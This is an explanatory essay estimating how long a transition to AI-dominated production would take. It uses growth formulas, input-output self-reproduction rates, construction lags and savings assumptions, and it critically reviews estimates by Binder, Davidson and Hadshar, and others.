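# How Long a Transition to AI-Dominated Production Would Take, Given the Time Needed to Build Compute, Power and Factories

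## What is being timed, and the arithmetic of growth

The transition to AI-dominated production is a hypothetical period that begins when artificial intelligence (AI) can do nearly all productive tasks at a cost competitive with human wages. It ends when AI systems, and the machines they direct, do most of the work that goes into output. The transition would require a great deal of building, because even an AI system that could run a steelworks still needs chips, electricity, and a steelworks whose machines it can control. Some economists and AI researchers expect this building to take a few years and others expect many decades, partly because they are timing different things.

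### Where the transition starts and stops

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, come closest to this definition. They measure from the first roughly human-level AI to either of two end points: when AI far exceeds humans in almost all areas, or when AI does almost all economically productive work. Only the second marks the end of the transition to AI-dominated production. The two could be years apart, because an AI might outclass every living scientist while it runs in a handful of data centres and people still do physical work such as pouring concrete.

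Cost matters as much as ability in deciding when the transition starts. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do "at a competitive cost". A system that matches an accountant but costs ten times an accountant's salary would not start the transition. Rising wages can start it, however, even if the machines stop improving. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) works through a model in which robots can do all human work but are expensive. As ordinary capital accumulates, wages rise, and past a certain ratio of capital to workers it pays to build the robots anyway.

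Automating "nearly all" tasks is a looser condition than full automation, in which machines can replace human labour in every task production needs. Most of the growth models assume full automation. Binder thinks the gap is small because people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. By this reasoning, if humans must still do one task in twenty, production can grow about twentyfold before it runs short of workers. The arithmetic seems right, provided the freed workers can learn the remaining tasks and live where the work is.

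### Arrival, building and adoption

Three clocks run through this debate, and forecasts often mix them.

Arrival is the date at which capable AI exists. Binder remarks that nobody knows whether that means 2030 or 2050. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the researcher Tom Davidson's modelling, gives an estimate of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. This estimate also concerns arrival, because it measures what AI is able to do rather than how many chips and robots have been installed to do it.

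Building time is the number of years it takes to make the physical equipment that AI workers need. An operator can copy a trained model's files in minutes, but each copy needs a processor and a power supply to run, and physical work also requires motors and grippers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the cost of the processor by dividing a best-guess figure for the computation a human brain performs by the computation a dollar of hardware delivers in a year. They get about $15,000 of hardware for each human-equivalent worker. At that price, chips for a workforce the size of America's 165 million would cost roughly $2.5 trillion. The brain figure is very uncertain, so the total could be far too high or too low, but the chips would still have to be manufactured.

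Adoption is the time that firms, regulators and customers take to put working technology to use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that during the Covid pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because of a rule on advance notice of meetings. Faster science would not have shortened that delay. Building takes under ten years, so a few years of adoption lag would be a large share of the total. Binder thinks adoption matters little, because firms took up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer. He calls a few years of lag a "rounding error", but he is comparing it with the uncertainty about when the technology will arrive, which spans decades.

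Comparing estimates is misleading when they time different periods. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen this century. That probability covers both AI's arrival and everything after it, so we can't work out from it how long the building would take.

### The formula

One equation covers the building time well enough to show where the disagreements sit:

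T = L + ln(M)/g

T is the length of the transition in years, L is the initial delay before rapid growth begins, M is the factor by which the relevant capital must grow, and g is its continuous growth rate. Capital stays at its starting level for L years and then grows exponentially, so after t years it has multiplied by e^(g(t − L)). The transition ends when this factor equals M, which gives T = L + ln(M)/g.

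A quantity growing at a steady annual rate g has a doubling time of 0.69/g years. Suppose the stock of chips, robots and power plants must grow a hundredfold, and that growth starts at once (M = 100, L = 0). The expansion takes the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, divided by g. That is 154 years at 3% a year, 15 years at 30%, and 6.6 years at 70%.

| | g = 3% a year | g = 30% a year | g = 70% a year |
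|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 23 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| Capital must grow 10 times | 77 years | 7.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Capital must grow 100 times | 154 years | 15 years | 6.6 years |
| Capital must grow 1,000 times | 230 years | 23 years | 9.9 years |

The same model gives transition times ranging from years to centuries, mostly because of differences in g. If the capital needed turns out to be ten times the estimate, the transition takes only 3.3 years longer at the fastest growth rate in the table, but 77 years longer at the slowest. The exact amount of compute or power required therefore matters more to people who expect slow growth.

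Continuous rates differ slightly from the annual percentages in news reports. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising 30% above its previous peak within a year, which is a continuous rate of 26%. At that rate, a hundredfold expansion takes between 17 and 18 years.

### What sets the growth rate

Trammell and Korinek give the simplest account of g. Let A be the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, s the share of output that owners reinvest, and d the share of machines that wear out each year. Capital then grows at the rate g = sA − d. Suppose each machine builds one copy a year and 5% of machines wear out each year. If owners reinvest three quarters of output, g is 70% and the hundredfold expansion takes 6.6 years. If they reinvest a fifth, with the same technology, g is 15% and the expansion takes 31 years.

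This does not happen today because machines need workers, and reinvestment cannot produce more workers. An extra factory without staff produces nothing, so rich economies consume most of what they make (about four fifths in the United States, by Binder's count) and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Full automation removes that limit. Binder uses official accounts of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that an automated economy could double in size roughly every year.

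*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, challenges the strong assumption that g is constant. Steady exponential growth requires output to rise exactly in proportion to capital, a condition economists call a knife edge. If output equals capital raised to a power α, growth eventually fades from diminishing returns when α is even slightly below one, and accelerates without limit when α is slightly above one.

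The objection is correct about the long run, but the transition is a finite expansion. If growth starts at 70% a year, machines don't wear out, and α is 0.95, a hundredfold expansion takes 7.4 years, compared with 6.6 at a constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek give 0.95 as capital's share of income after full automation if natural resources take the other 5%. With α at 1.05, the expansion takes 5.9 years. The objection matters only if α is much lower. At one third, roughly capital's share of income today, the same expansion takes 44 years. The length of the transition therefore depends on whether machines replace labour or only add to the equipment used by a fixed number of workers.

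L counts a delay only once, but a construction lag, the time between committing resources to a plant and the plant's producing anything, recurs with every generation of factories and so also lowers g. If machines would grow at 70% with no lag, a six-month lag on each new machine cuts the rate to about 54% and stretches the hundredfold expansion to 8.6 years. In the 71-industry model of Binder's technical companion piece, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, lags both postpone the shift toward rapid growth and reduce the rate the economy reaches afterwards. Similarly, a one-off period of hesitation over adoption adds to L, while a permit that every new power station must wait for lowers g.

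### The starting point

M has no single value, since each input starts from a different level. World output has grown about 3% a year in modern times, doubling roughly every 23 years. The United States puts about 13% of its output into structures, equipment and housing each year, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Binder describes the number of autonomous robots as "near zero".

Robots therefore need an enormous M, but their number can also grow very fast, because a modest industry making car-like parts could produce millions of them. Electricity supply is already large, so it needs fewer doublings, but each one requires heavy construction. In the same 71-industry model, with the cost of robots included and factories running their present hours, the economy eventually doubles every 1.3 years, but utilities take 4.3 years to double for the first time. About three of those 4.3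 years behave like L. The formula is best applied to each input separately, and the input with the longest T sets the pace unless producers can find a substitute for it.

### What "takeoff" means

Much of the older literature is about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The same three ranges appear in Kokotajlo's study for the research group AI Impacts and in the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom models the speed as the effort going into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. His equation describes growth in intelligence and does not include factories.

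Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses economic output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles; otherwise it is fast. In continuously compounded terms, slow takeoff requires growth to average at least 17% a year for four years before it reaches 69% for one year.

The two vocabularies conflict. A five-year takeoff is "moderate" for Bostrom and may well be "slow" for Christiano, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "slow" for anything from years to decades. Christiano's slow takeoff would still be very fast by historical standards. A hundredfold expansion takes 27 years at a steady 17% a year, compared with 154 years at today's pace.

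Kokotajlo used estimates of world output going back to prehistory to check whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense had a precedent. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records for those periods are sparse, and a doubling of output over a thousand years is a poor guide to one over a single year.

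Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, rejects the economic framing. In an annotated conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he predicts that growth will stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent system abruptly ends the human economy. He argues that regulation and institutional habit would keep weaker AI from doubling world output first. If he is right, output figures would give almost no warning of the takeoff.

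*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI progress could be gradual in technical terms and still fail the test, because its effect on output may arrive late and all at once. A reply, apparently by Christiano, offers a way to check this with a simple model in which AI output is added to human output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year as AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Total output also doubles over the preceding four years, but only if ordinary human growth is included. AI output that grows much faster than this fails the test. The reply raises its writer's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%.

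### Three answers

The shortest estimates, a decade or less, come from Binder and from Davidson and Hadshar. Davidson and Hadshar's essay *The Industrial Explosion* argues that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Economic models in which investment in compute sets the pace, such as GATE, built by the research group Epoch AI, give one to two decades. Most economists, according to *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. That outlook implies a transition of many decades or longer, and Jones and Tonetti support it with a model of gradual automation fitted to some seventy years of US data.

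Some forecasts of slow growth don't estimate how long it would take to build compute, power and factories. Binder complains that one widely cited estimate, a gain of about 1% in US output over ten years, in effect holds AI at its 2023 abilities. An estimate made that way assumes the transition never begins, so it can't be used to estimate how long the transition would last.

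## How fast a fully automated economy could copy its own capital

The case for a short transition depends mostly on how quickly machines could build more machines without people to run them. Davidson and Hadshar arrive at a doubling time of one year, and so does Binder. All three start from today's physical technology and assume that AI can control it.

### Why labour limits growth today

The owner of a machine shop with ten lathes and ten machinists stops buying lathes once another would earn less than the interest on its price. Across the economy, firms add equipment until the return falls to the going rate, roughly 5% a year after inflation. After that, capital can grow only as fast as the workforce grows or new technology makes each worker more productive.

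If the owner can buy a robot machinist with each lathe, the eleventh pair produces as much as the first, and so does the thousandth, provided there is enough steel and power. An economy that builds its own workers could therefore grow just by making more of the machines it already has. Binder points out that economists' usual view, that the richest countries need new ideas to keep growing, rests on the assumption that workers can't be manufactured.

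Robots look cheap enough to pay for themselves quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first of Binder's technical posts from 2026, assumes a mass-produced humanoid body costing $30,000. Working around the clock at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. A server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, would replace the mental work of about 130 people if a quadrillion operations a second is enough to match a human brain. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in under three weeks.

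Payback times this short show why investors would invest quickly, but they overstate how fast the economy would grow afterwards. They are based on valuing a robot's work at a human wage, which would fall once robots were plentiful. Binder himself estimates that robots and chips could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage. A better estimate must be based on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment.

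### Two quick estimates

A factory that contains $1 billion of equipment and adds $1 billion of value a year could copy itself in a year if it made factories. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* applies this calculation to US manufacturing in 2022 and finds that copying would take about two years.

The essay prints $2.6bn of value added and $5.4bn of capital, but both figures must be in trillions. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* release puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2.68 trillion. The capital figure is plausible on the same scale, since the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives $8.6 trillion for private business equipment across all industries that year. The essay's formula is also inverted. As printed, it divides value added by capital, which gives half a year. The two-year figure comes from dividing capital by value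 added.

Two years is strictly a payback time. If new factories start producing at once and all their output goes into building more factories, capital grows at 50% a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, growth drops to 40% and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years. The ratio also leaves out the mines, railways and power stations that supply manufacturers, and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

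To get from two years to "1 year or less", Davidson and Hadshar assume that very capable AI management would get two to four times as much out of the same equipment. Binder's analysis suggests a much smaller gain, closer to 10% or 15%. In the US plant statistics he uses, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he attributes only a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as management and worker skill.

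Their other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot takes to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night does three times as many hours, and expert AI direction might double its output per hour, so it earns $240,000. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. (The printed formula is upside down here too, dividing the wage by the cost.)

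Davidson and Hadshar think the five-month estimate is too short. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the factory's owner spreads its cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the cost of each new factory would have to be recovered within that year, making the charge ten times larger. With a five-month doubling time, factories would also cost more because they would have to be built in weeks, rather than the one to two years they take now. These problems ease at a doubling time of around two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve that figure because half of a robot's cost may be human thinking that AI would supply almost free.

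They rightly give this second method less weight, since it assumes human wages stay at their current level. Their estimates of the doubling time are also inconsistent. The body of the essay puts it "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends at "a few years". The longer figure better fits the precedents they list. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

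### From industry accounts to a growth rate

Binder's method follows the whole supply chain using input-output tables, a format the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each column lists the inputs one industry needs to produce a dollar of output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth these input requirements allow, which is called the maximum self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate.

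The calculation needs three sets of numbers:

- A is the table of inputs that industries use up, such as the steel in a car.
- B is the capital each industry must have installed for every dollar of annual output, such as the presses in the car plant.
- D is the capital that wears out each year for every dollar of output.

Let x be the list of industries' outputs. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, output has exactly three uses:

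x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Industries use up the first part, replace worn-out capital with the second, and install the third as new capacity. Solving the equation means finding the mix of industries that maximizes g.

An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One industry makes materials and the other makes machines.

| Needed per dollar of annual output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
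|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines installed | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines wearing out each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

Suppose the machine industry produces $100 of machines a year and uses $40 of materials to do it. The materials industry uses $10 of its own output, so it must produce $50. Each industry needs $100 of installed machines, for a total of $200, of which $20 wear out each year. That leaves $80 of new machines to add to the stock of $200, so the economy grows at 40% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. An economy with a different mix has a surplus of one good and a shortage of the other, and can't keep up that pace.

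Matrix algebra can solve the same problem for hundreds of industries. Rearranging the equation gives (I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the best mix of industries, x, by the matrix on the left changes only its scale, so x is an eigenvector of that matrix and the scaling factor, 1/g, is its eigenvalue. In the example, the matrix has rows (1.25, 0.625) and (2.5, 1.25) and the eigenvalue is 2.5, so g is 1/2.5, or 0.4. A matrix of this kind has only one eigenvector in which every industry's output is positive, so the solution is unique.

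Binder takes the recipes from the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries in the form he uses. The private equipment and structures total about $27 trillion. He adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because factories depend on these though their owners don't pay for them directly.

Some evidence suggests that the method works. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he projected only one material five years ahead, while Binder applies the same kind of table to an economy with no human workers and a very different mix of industries.

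### The results

Binder calculates the rate for several working schedules and then adds costs one at a time. The "emergency" utilisation figure comes from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce if they ran around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The table gives continuous annual growth rates, so 0.59 means 59% a year.

| Assumption, each added to those above | Present schedules and output | Full capacity, present shifts | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
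|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction takes time | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At emergency utilisation, the doubling time rises from 0.8 years in the first row to 1.2 years with construction lags and 2.2 years with consumption. A hundredfold expansion would take 7.8 years at a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year and about 14 years at 0.32.

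Running plants for longer raises growth so much because the same machines then produce more. In the two-industry example, doubling everyone's hours halves the machines needed per dollar of output and raises growth from 40% to 90%. Growth more than doubles because *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that wear depends on age, so a machine that runs twice as many hours a day still lasts as many years. This assumption is reasonable for buildings but optimistic for presses and lathes. If wear rose in proportion to use, the emergency rate would drop by only 2.5 percentage points.

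Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate only slightly at Binder's central prices, from 0.85 to 0.79 per year. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but his own technical results show it cutting the rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5. The economy would still grow very fast by historical standards.

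The third row roughly allows for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. The correction is small if extraction needs twice as much capital, but severe if it needs ten times as much.

Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs spending now against having more later:

g = (r − ρ)/θ

Here r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. His results match a ρ of about 10% a year and a θ of 1.5, to within rounding. With these values, the planner reinvests a little over half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Economists surveyed about θ most often chose 1, and their average was 1.35, while estimates run up to 2. If θ is 2, the growth rate is about 25% a year and doubling takes 2.8 years.

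If owners reinvested only a fifth of output after replacement, growth would be about 12% a year. Binder reasonably replies that people save more when returns are high, and that those who don't lose out to competitors. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. That gives governments and firms a motive to reinvest, but they might not choose to, or voters might not let them.

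### Why delays slow growth without stopping it

A short derivation gives the cost of construction lags. Suppose each unit of working capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each new unit starts work after a lag of τ years. Capital K then grows at a rate set by how much capital was producing τ years ago:

dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

Try steady growth, with K proportional to e^(gt). The left side becomes g·e^(gt) and the right side a·e^(g(t − τ)). Dividing both by e^(gt) leaves

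g = a·e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a lag costs more when growth is faster. Materials locked up for a year could have become 2.2 times as much capital in an economy growing at 79%, but only 1.03 times as much in one growing at 3%. As growth slows, the cost of waiting falls too, and the two settle at a positive rate. With a at 0.79, Binder's figure for an economy that pays for its robots and computing, solving the equation numerically gives:

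| Lag on all new capital | Growth rate | Doubling time | Hundredfold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 5.8 years |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 7.8 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 12 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 19 years |

No finite lag brings growth to zero. When g is zero, the right side of the equation equals a, which is positive. As g rises, the right side shrinks and the left side grows, so the two sides are equal at some positive growth rate. Under this formula, a lag of about 109 years would be needed to hold growth to 3%, but a lag of 4.3 years is enough to bring it below 26%, the continuous rate that matches Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth.

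The simple formula agrees well with the full calculation. With a half-year lag on both structures and equipment, the 398-industry model gives 0.58. The formula slightly underestimates the doubling time when lags are long, because it includes wear in *a* but ignores the time replacement parts take to arrive. If a tenth of capital wears out each year and replacements take as long to arrive as other capital, a five-year lag gives a doubling time of 3.3 years instead of 2.9.

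The length of the lags would depend largely on how long factories take to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts this at one to two years for most factories and about six months for current best practice, citing Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, built in 168 days. Other accounts say the plant took ten months. The 168 days appear to be working days from permits to finished building, which is nearly eight calendar months at five days a week. Ten months is roughly the time from the ground-breaking in January 2019 to the first trial cars that October. The second figure is the better measure of the construction lag, because the lag ends only when the plant produces something.

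This doesn't overturn Binder's result, because builders commit materials gradually and the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. A ten-month project therefore has an effective lag of five months, and the six months he assumes for structures correspond to a one-year build. If every factory took two years to build, the effective lag would be a year. With equipment lags of about five weeks, growth would then fall from 0.66 for one-year builds to 0.59, before any allowance for costlier mining and fuel.

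He leaves out the time buyers spend waiting in a manufacturer's order queue. A power transformer takes around three months to make, even when its lead time is several years. Leaving out the queue is fair for an economy already growing at its maximum steady rate, because queues form when there are too few transformer factories, and an economy with the best mix of industries has enough. Today's economy does have those queues, and they won't clear until somebody builds the missing factories.

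Lags also limit the gains from better technology. With a two-year lag, doubling a from 0.79 to 1.58 raises growth only from 0.37 to 0.54. An economy that already had very productive machines would gain more from building faster than from improving the machines further.

### What changes if production methods change

All these figures assume that industries keep their 2017 production methods, which firms chose when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder notes that those methods suit a robot economy poorly. When he lets industries switch to other existing or past methods, his central range for the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling times of roughly four to eight months.

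The most secure gain comes from removing what only people need. An automated mining company has no use for offices, payroll departments or staff lunches, and its trucks don't need cabs. With construction lags included, cutting these costs raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88. (The 0.68 is higher than the 0.59 above because it leaves out costlier mining and fuel, and sets lags industry by industry.)

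Building cheaper, shorter-lived equipment would also speed up the copying. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when capital earns 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, it would be a negligible fraction of the capital stock for nearly all its life. It would be better to build a less durable machine and spend the savings on another one. It is unclear how far engineers could take this. Binder's upper limits for each type of equipment are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, and he says they are not based on empirical data about such savings.

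Binder gets the rest from older methods that used more labour and less capital. Once robots do the work cheaply, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest machinery may beat a modern mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. He calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with equipment. His model can choose among recipes from five years between 1947 and 2017 for the 97 industries whose products he can compare. He gets 1.12 when he uses only goods measured in physical units such as tons and removes costs that only people create. Adding less comparable goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment raises this to between 1.69 and 1.84.

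The lower end of the range is therefore better supported than the upper end. A modern factory can't always use 1947 steel, and nobody has tried to run an old mill with robots. The range also assumes no consumption. If people consumed half the output left after replacement, the rates would fall to between 0.5 and 1. Binder also hasn't recalculated how the changed methods would affect demand for minerals and fuel.

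### How far to trust the estimate

Agreement between estimates gives Binder's one-year doubling less support than it seems to, because the estimates are not all independent. Binder says his figure is in line with several others that assume full automation, including the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 growth model and the work of Davidson and Hadshar. Hanson did use a different method, modeling the economy as a whole without separate industries. But Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting their factory calculation, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his. Binder also mentions the researcher Carl Shulman, who in 2023 described growth far beyond the few percentage points most economists expect, but Binder gives no figure from Shulman to compare.

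The series appeared as forum posts and has not been peer reviewed. Binder, whose doctorate is in physics, says he wrote the appendices with heavy AI assistance and that they are less polished than the main text. The appendices contain the equations and explain how he treated the data, so an error there could change the results. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing costs, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

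Two checks suggest that the result does not come from a single quirk in the US data. Using coarser international accounts for 18 rich countries, Binder finds free-labour rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Ireland and Britain because of faulty data. The US rate on those accounts is 0.54. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the US calculation with 71 industries and gets 0.57, close to the 0.61 from 398 industries. Both checks assume that an industry can double its output by doubling its inputs, so they do not test that assumption.

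Chips are a more specific weakness. The recipes cover 398 industries, but the capital figures cover only about 70 groups, so a chip plant gets the same ratio of capital to output as electronics manufacturing in general. Replying to readers as djbinder, he doubts that semiconductors would slow growth, because they account for little of the capital required. He concedes that he could be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector, and that if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he expects that cost to fall quickly.

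Full automation is the assumption that matters most, but it is less demanding here than it sounds, because the fastest-growing economy consists mainly of mines, factories, building sites and power plants. AI's inability to replace nurses or barristers would hardly affect the calculation. But machines must do everything on the industrial sites, including repairs and awkward installation work, or people must be free to do what remains. Economists might forecast slow growth because they expect governments to restrict the building or people to consume most of the gains, and Binder's own numbers show how much a low savings rate would matter. He therefore goes too far when he argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

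Vasco Grilo made a similar objection when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analysis shows that such growth is possible, but that we can learn "very little about its likelihood" from it. Still, if Binder is right about the maximum growth rate, anyone who expects a slow transition after full automation has to explain it by low investment, long delays, scarce resources or political choice, not by the productivity of existing machines.

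The calculation also assumes that every industry expands in exactly the right proportion, so that no new steel mill has to wait for ore. Markets coordinate this only roughly, and often badly during a boom. The economy would also have to reach those proportions first. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output today to 17.1% in the fastest-growing mix, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

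## How long it takes to turn today's economy into a self-expanding one

An automated economy couldn't reach its maximum growth rate until machinery's share of US output had risen about sixteenfold and primary metals' share elevenfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long that shift would take. In the most plausible cases, electricity output would double in four to five years, and again in roughly half that time.

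### Seeding an automated sector

Suppose a group of investors builds a set of fully automated mines, factories and power plants. Each year they buy a fraction s of GDP from the existing economy to add to these plants, and they reinvest everything the plants produce. Let K be the automated sector's capital, Y the old economy's annual output, and g the maximum self-reproduction rate. Then

dK/dt = gK + sY

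The first term is growth from reinvestment and the second is the investors' purchases. Starting from K = 0, the solution is

K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of annual output needs κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY, which gives

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/s)

At that point machines directed by AI supply half of all output, so t is close to the length of the whole transition.

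Binder sets a rough upper limit on s of 13% of GDP, the share that goes into structures, equipment and housing, because the rest of the economy makes consumer goods and services that automated factories can't use. With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, output doubles in 4.5 years if investors divert 13% of GDP and in 12.5 years if they divert 0.1%. The post gives about five years and about twelve, which match these results to within rounding.

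| Share of GDP diverted | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 8.8 years |

The starting share has little effect on how long the transition takes, because the time depends on the share's logarithm. A sector that starts with half the money needs about one more doubling to reach the same size, which takes 1.2 years when g is 0.6. Going from 13% to 0.1% is about seven halvings, which adds eight years. A small group of determined investors could therefore start the process without the wider economy's support, provided they kept reinvesting for a decade.

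A κ of 3, or $3 of capital per dollar of annual output, looks too high here because it describes the whole US economy, including houses. A sector that grows 60% a year from its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year per dollar of capital, so it needs at most $1.67 of capital per dollar of annual output. Using $1.67 cuts the wait from 4.5 years to 3.6.

On the other hand, 13% of GDP is a generous estimate of what investors could divert. Most US investment replaces worn-out equipment, so if investors diverted all of it, the old economy would run down while the new one grew. The formula also assumes that investors can buy all the machines they can pay for, but other firms don't currently have enough machine tools, steel and building crews to sell them 13% of GDP in automated factories.

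### A model with 71 industries

Binder's larger model tracks what each industry can supply and has no separate automated sector. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to run and how much to add. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. New construction can use only the goods left over after industries have consumed their inputs, replaced worn-out capital and supplied households.

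Household consumption and net exports stay at today's level, so nobody gets poorer and any growth must come from domestic plants. Each industry keeps its present methods, except that machines replace its workers.

The planner tries to end up with as much capital as possible, in the mix that grows fastest. A different goal would hardly change the early years. A planner who wanted the most shoes in fifteen years would still spend most of the time expanding machinery, metals and construction, and would build the shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a fast road.

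In Binder's results, machinery and primary metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which are mostly electricity, take longest. Electricity is already a large industry, so the planner can't expand it much by redirecting a small amount of investment from elsewhere. Each new power plant also needs a lot of capital relative to its output.

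Electricity is also the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy. A total in dollars would be misleading because the prices of machines and everything they make would change enormously, so Binder does not convert his results into GDP.

| Electricity output reaches | Present running hours | Emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
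| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The second doubling takes 1.9 years if plants keep their present hours and 1.4 years if they run around the clock (emergency utilisation). By the third doubling, the economy is growing at close to its maximum rate. If labour were free instead of carrying the cost of robots and computing, the first doubling would be only about two months shorter.

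Longer hours help most at the beginning. They raise the eventual growth rate by a third, from 0.53 to 0.71, but they bring the first doubling forward by nearly two years. This is probably because consumption doesn't rise, so all the extra output is available for investment. An economy that produces 100, consumes 80 and spends 15 replacing worn-out equipment has 5 left for expansion. If its plants run a fifth longer, it produces 120 and has 25 left.

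### Adding delays and consumption

These results assume that a new factory starts producing the day it is paid for, and that households never get richer. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* relaxes both assumptions. The next table gives the number of years until electricity output doubles and quadruples from today's level, all at emergency utilisation.

| Maximum share of GDP saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
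|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

With a half-year lag and 50% saving, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If later doublings also take 2.3 years, electricity reaches ten times its present level in a little under ten years and a hundred times in about 17. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output.

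Which column applies depends on where the factories are built. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, puts the usual time to build a factory at 10 to 12 months in China and over two years in most Western countries. The effective lag is about half the construction time, so a half-year lag fits China and a one-year lag fits the United States at its present pace. In the one-year column, the first doubling takes nearly six years even with 50% saving. Binder expects robots working day and night to build faster than people do. That is plausible for later factories, but people would have to build the first ones.

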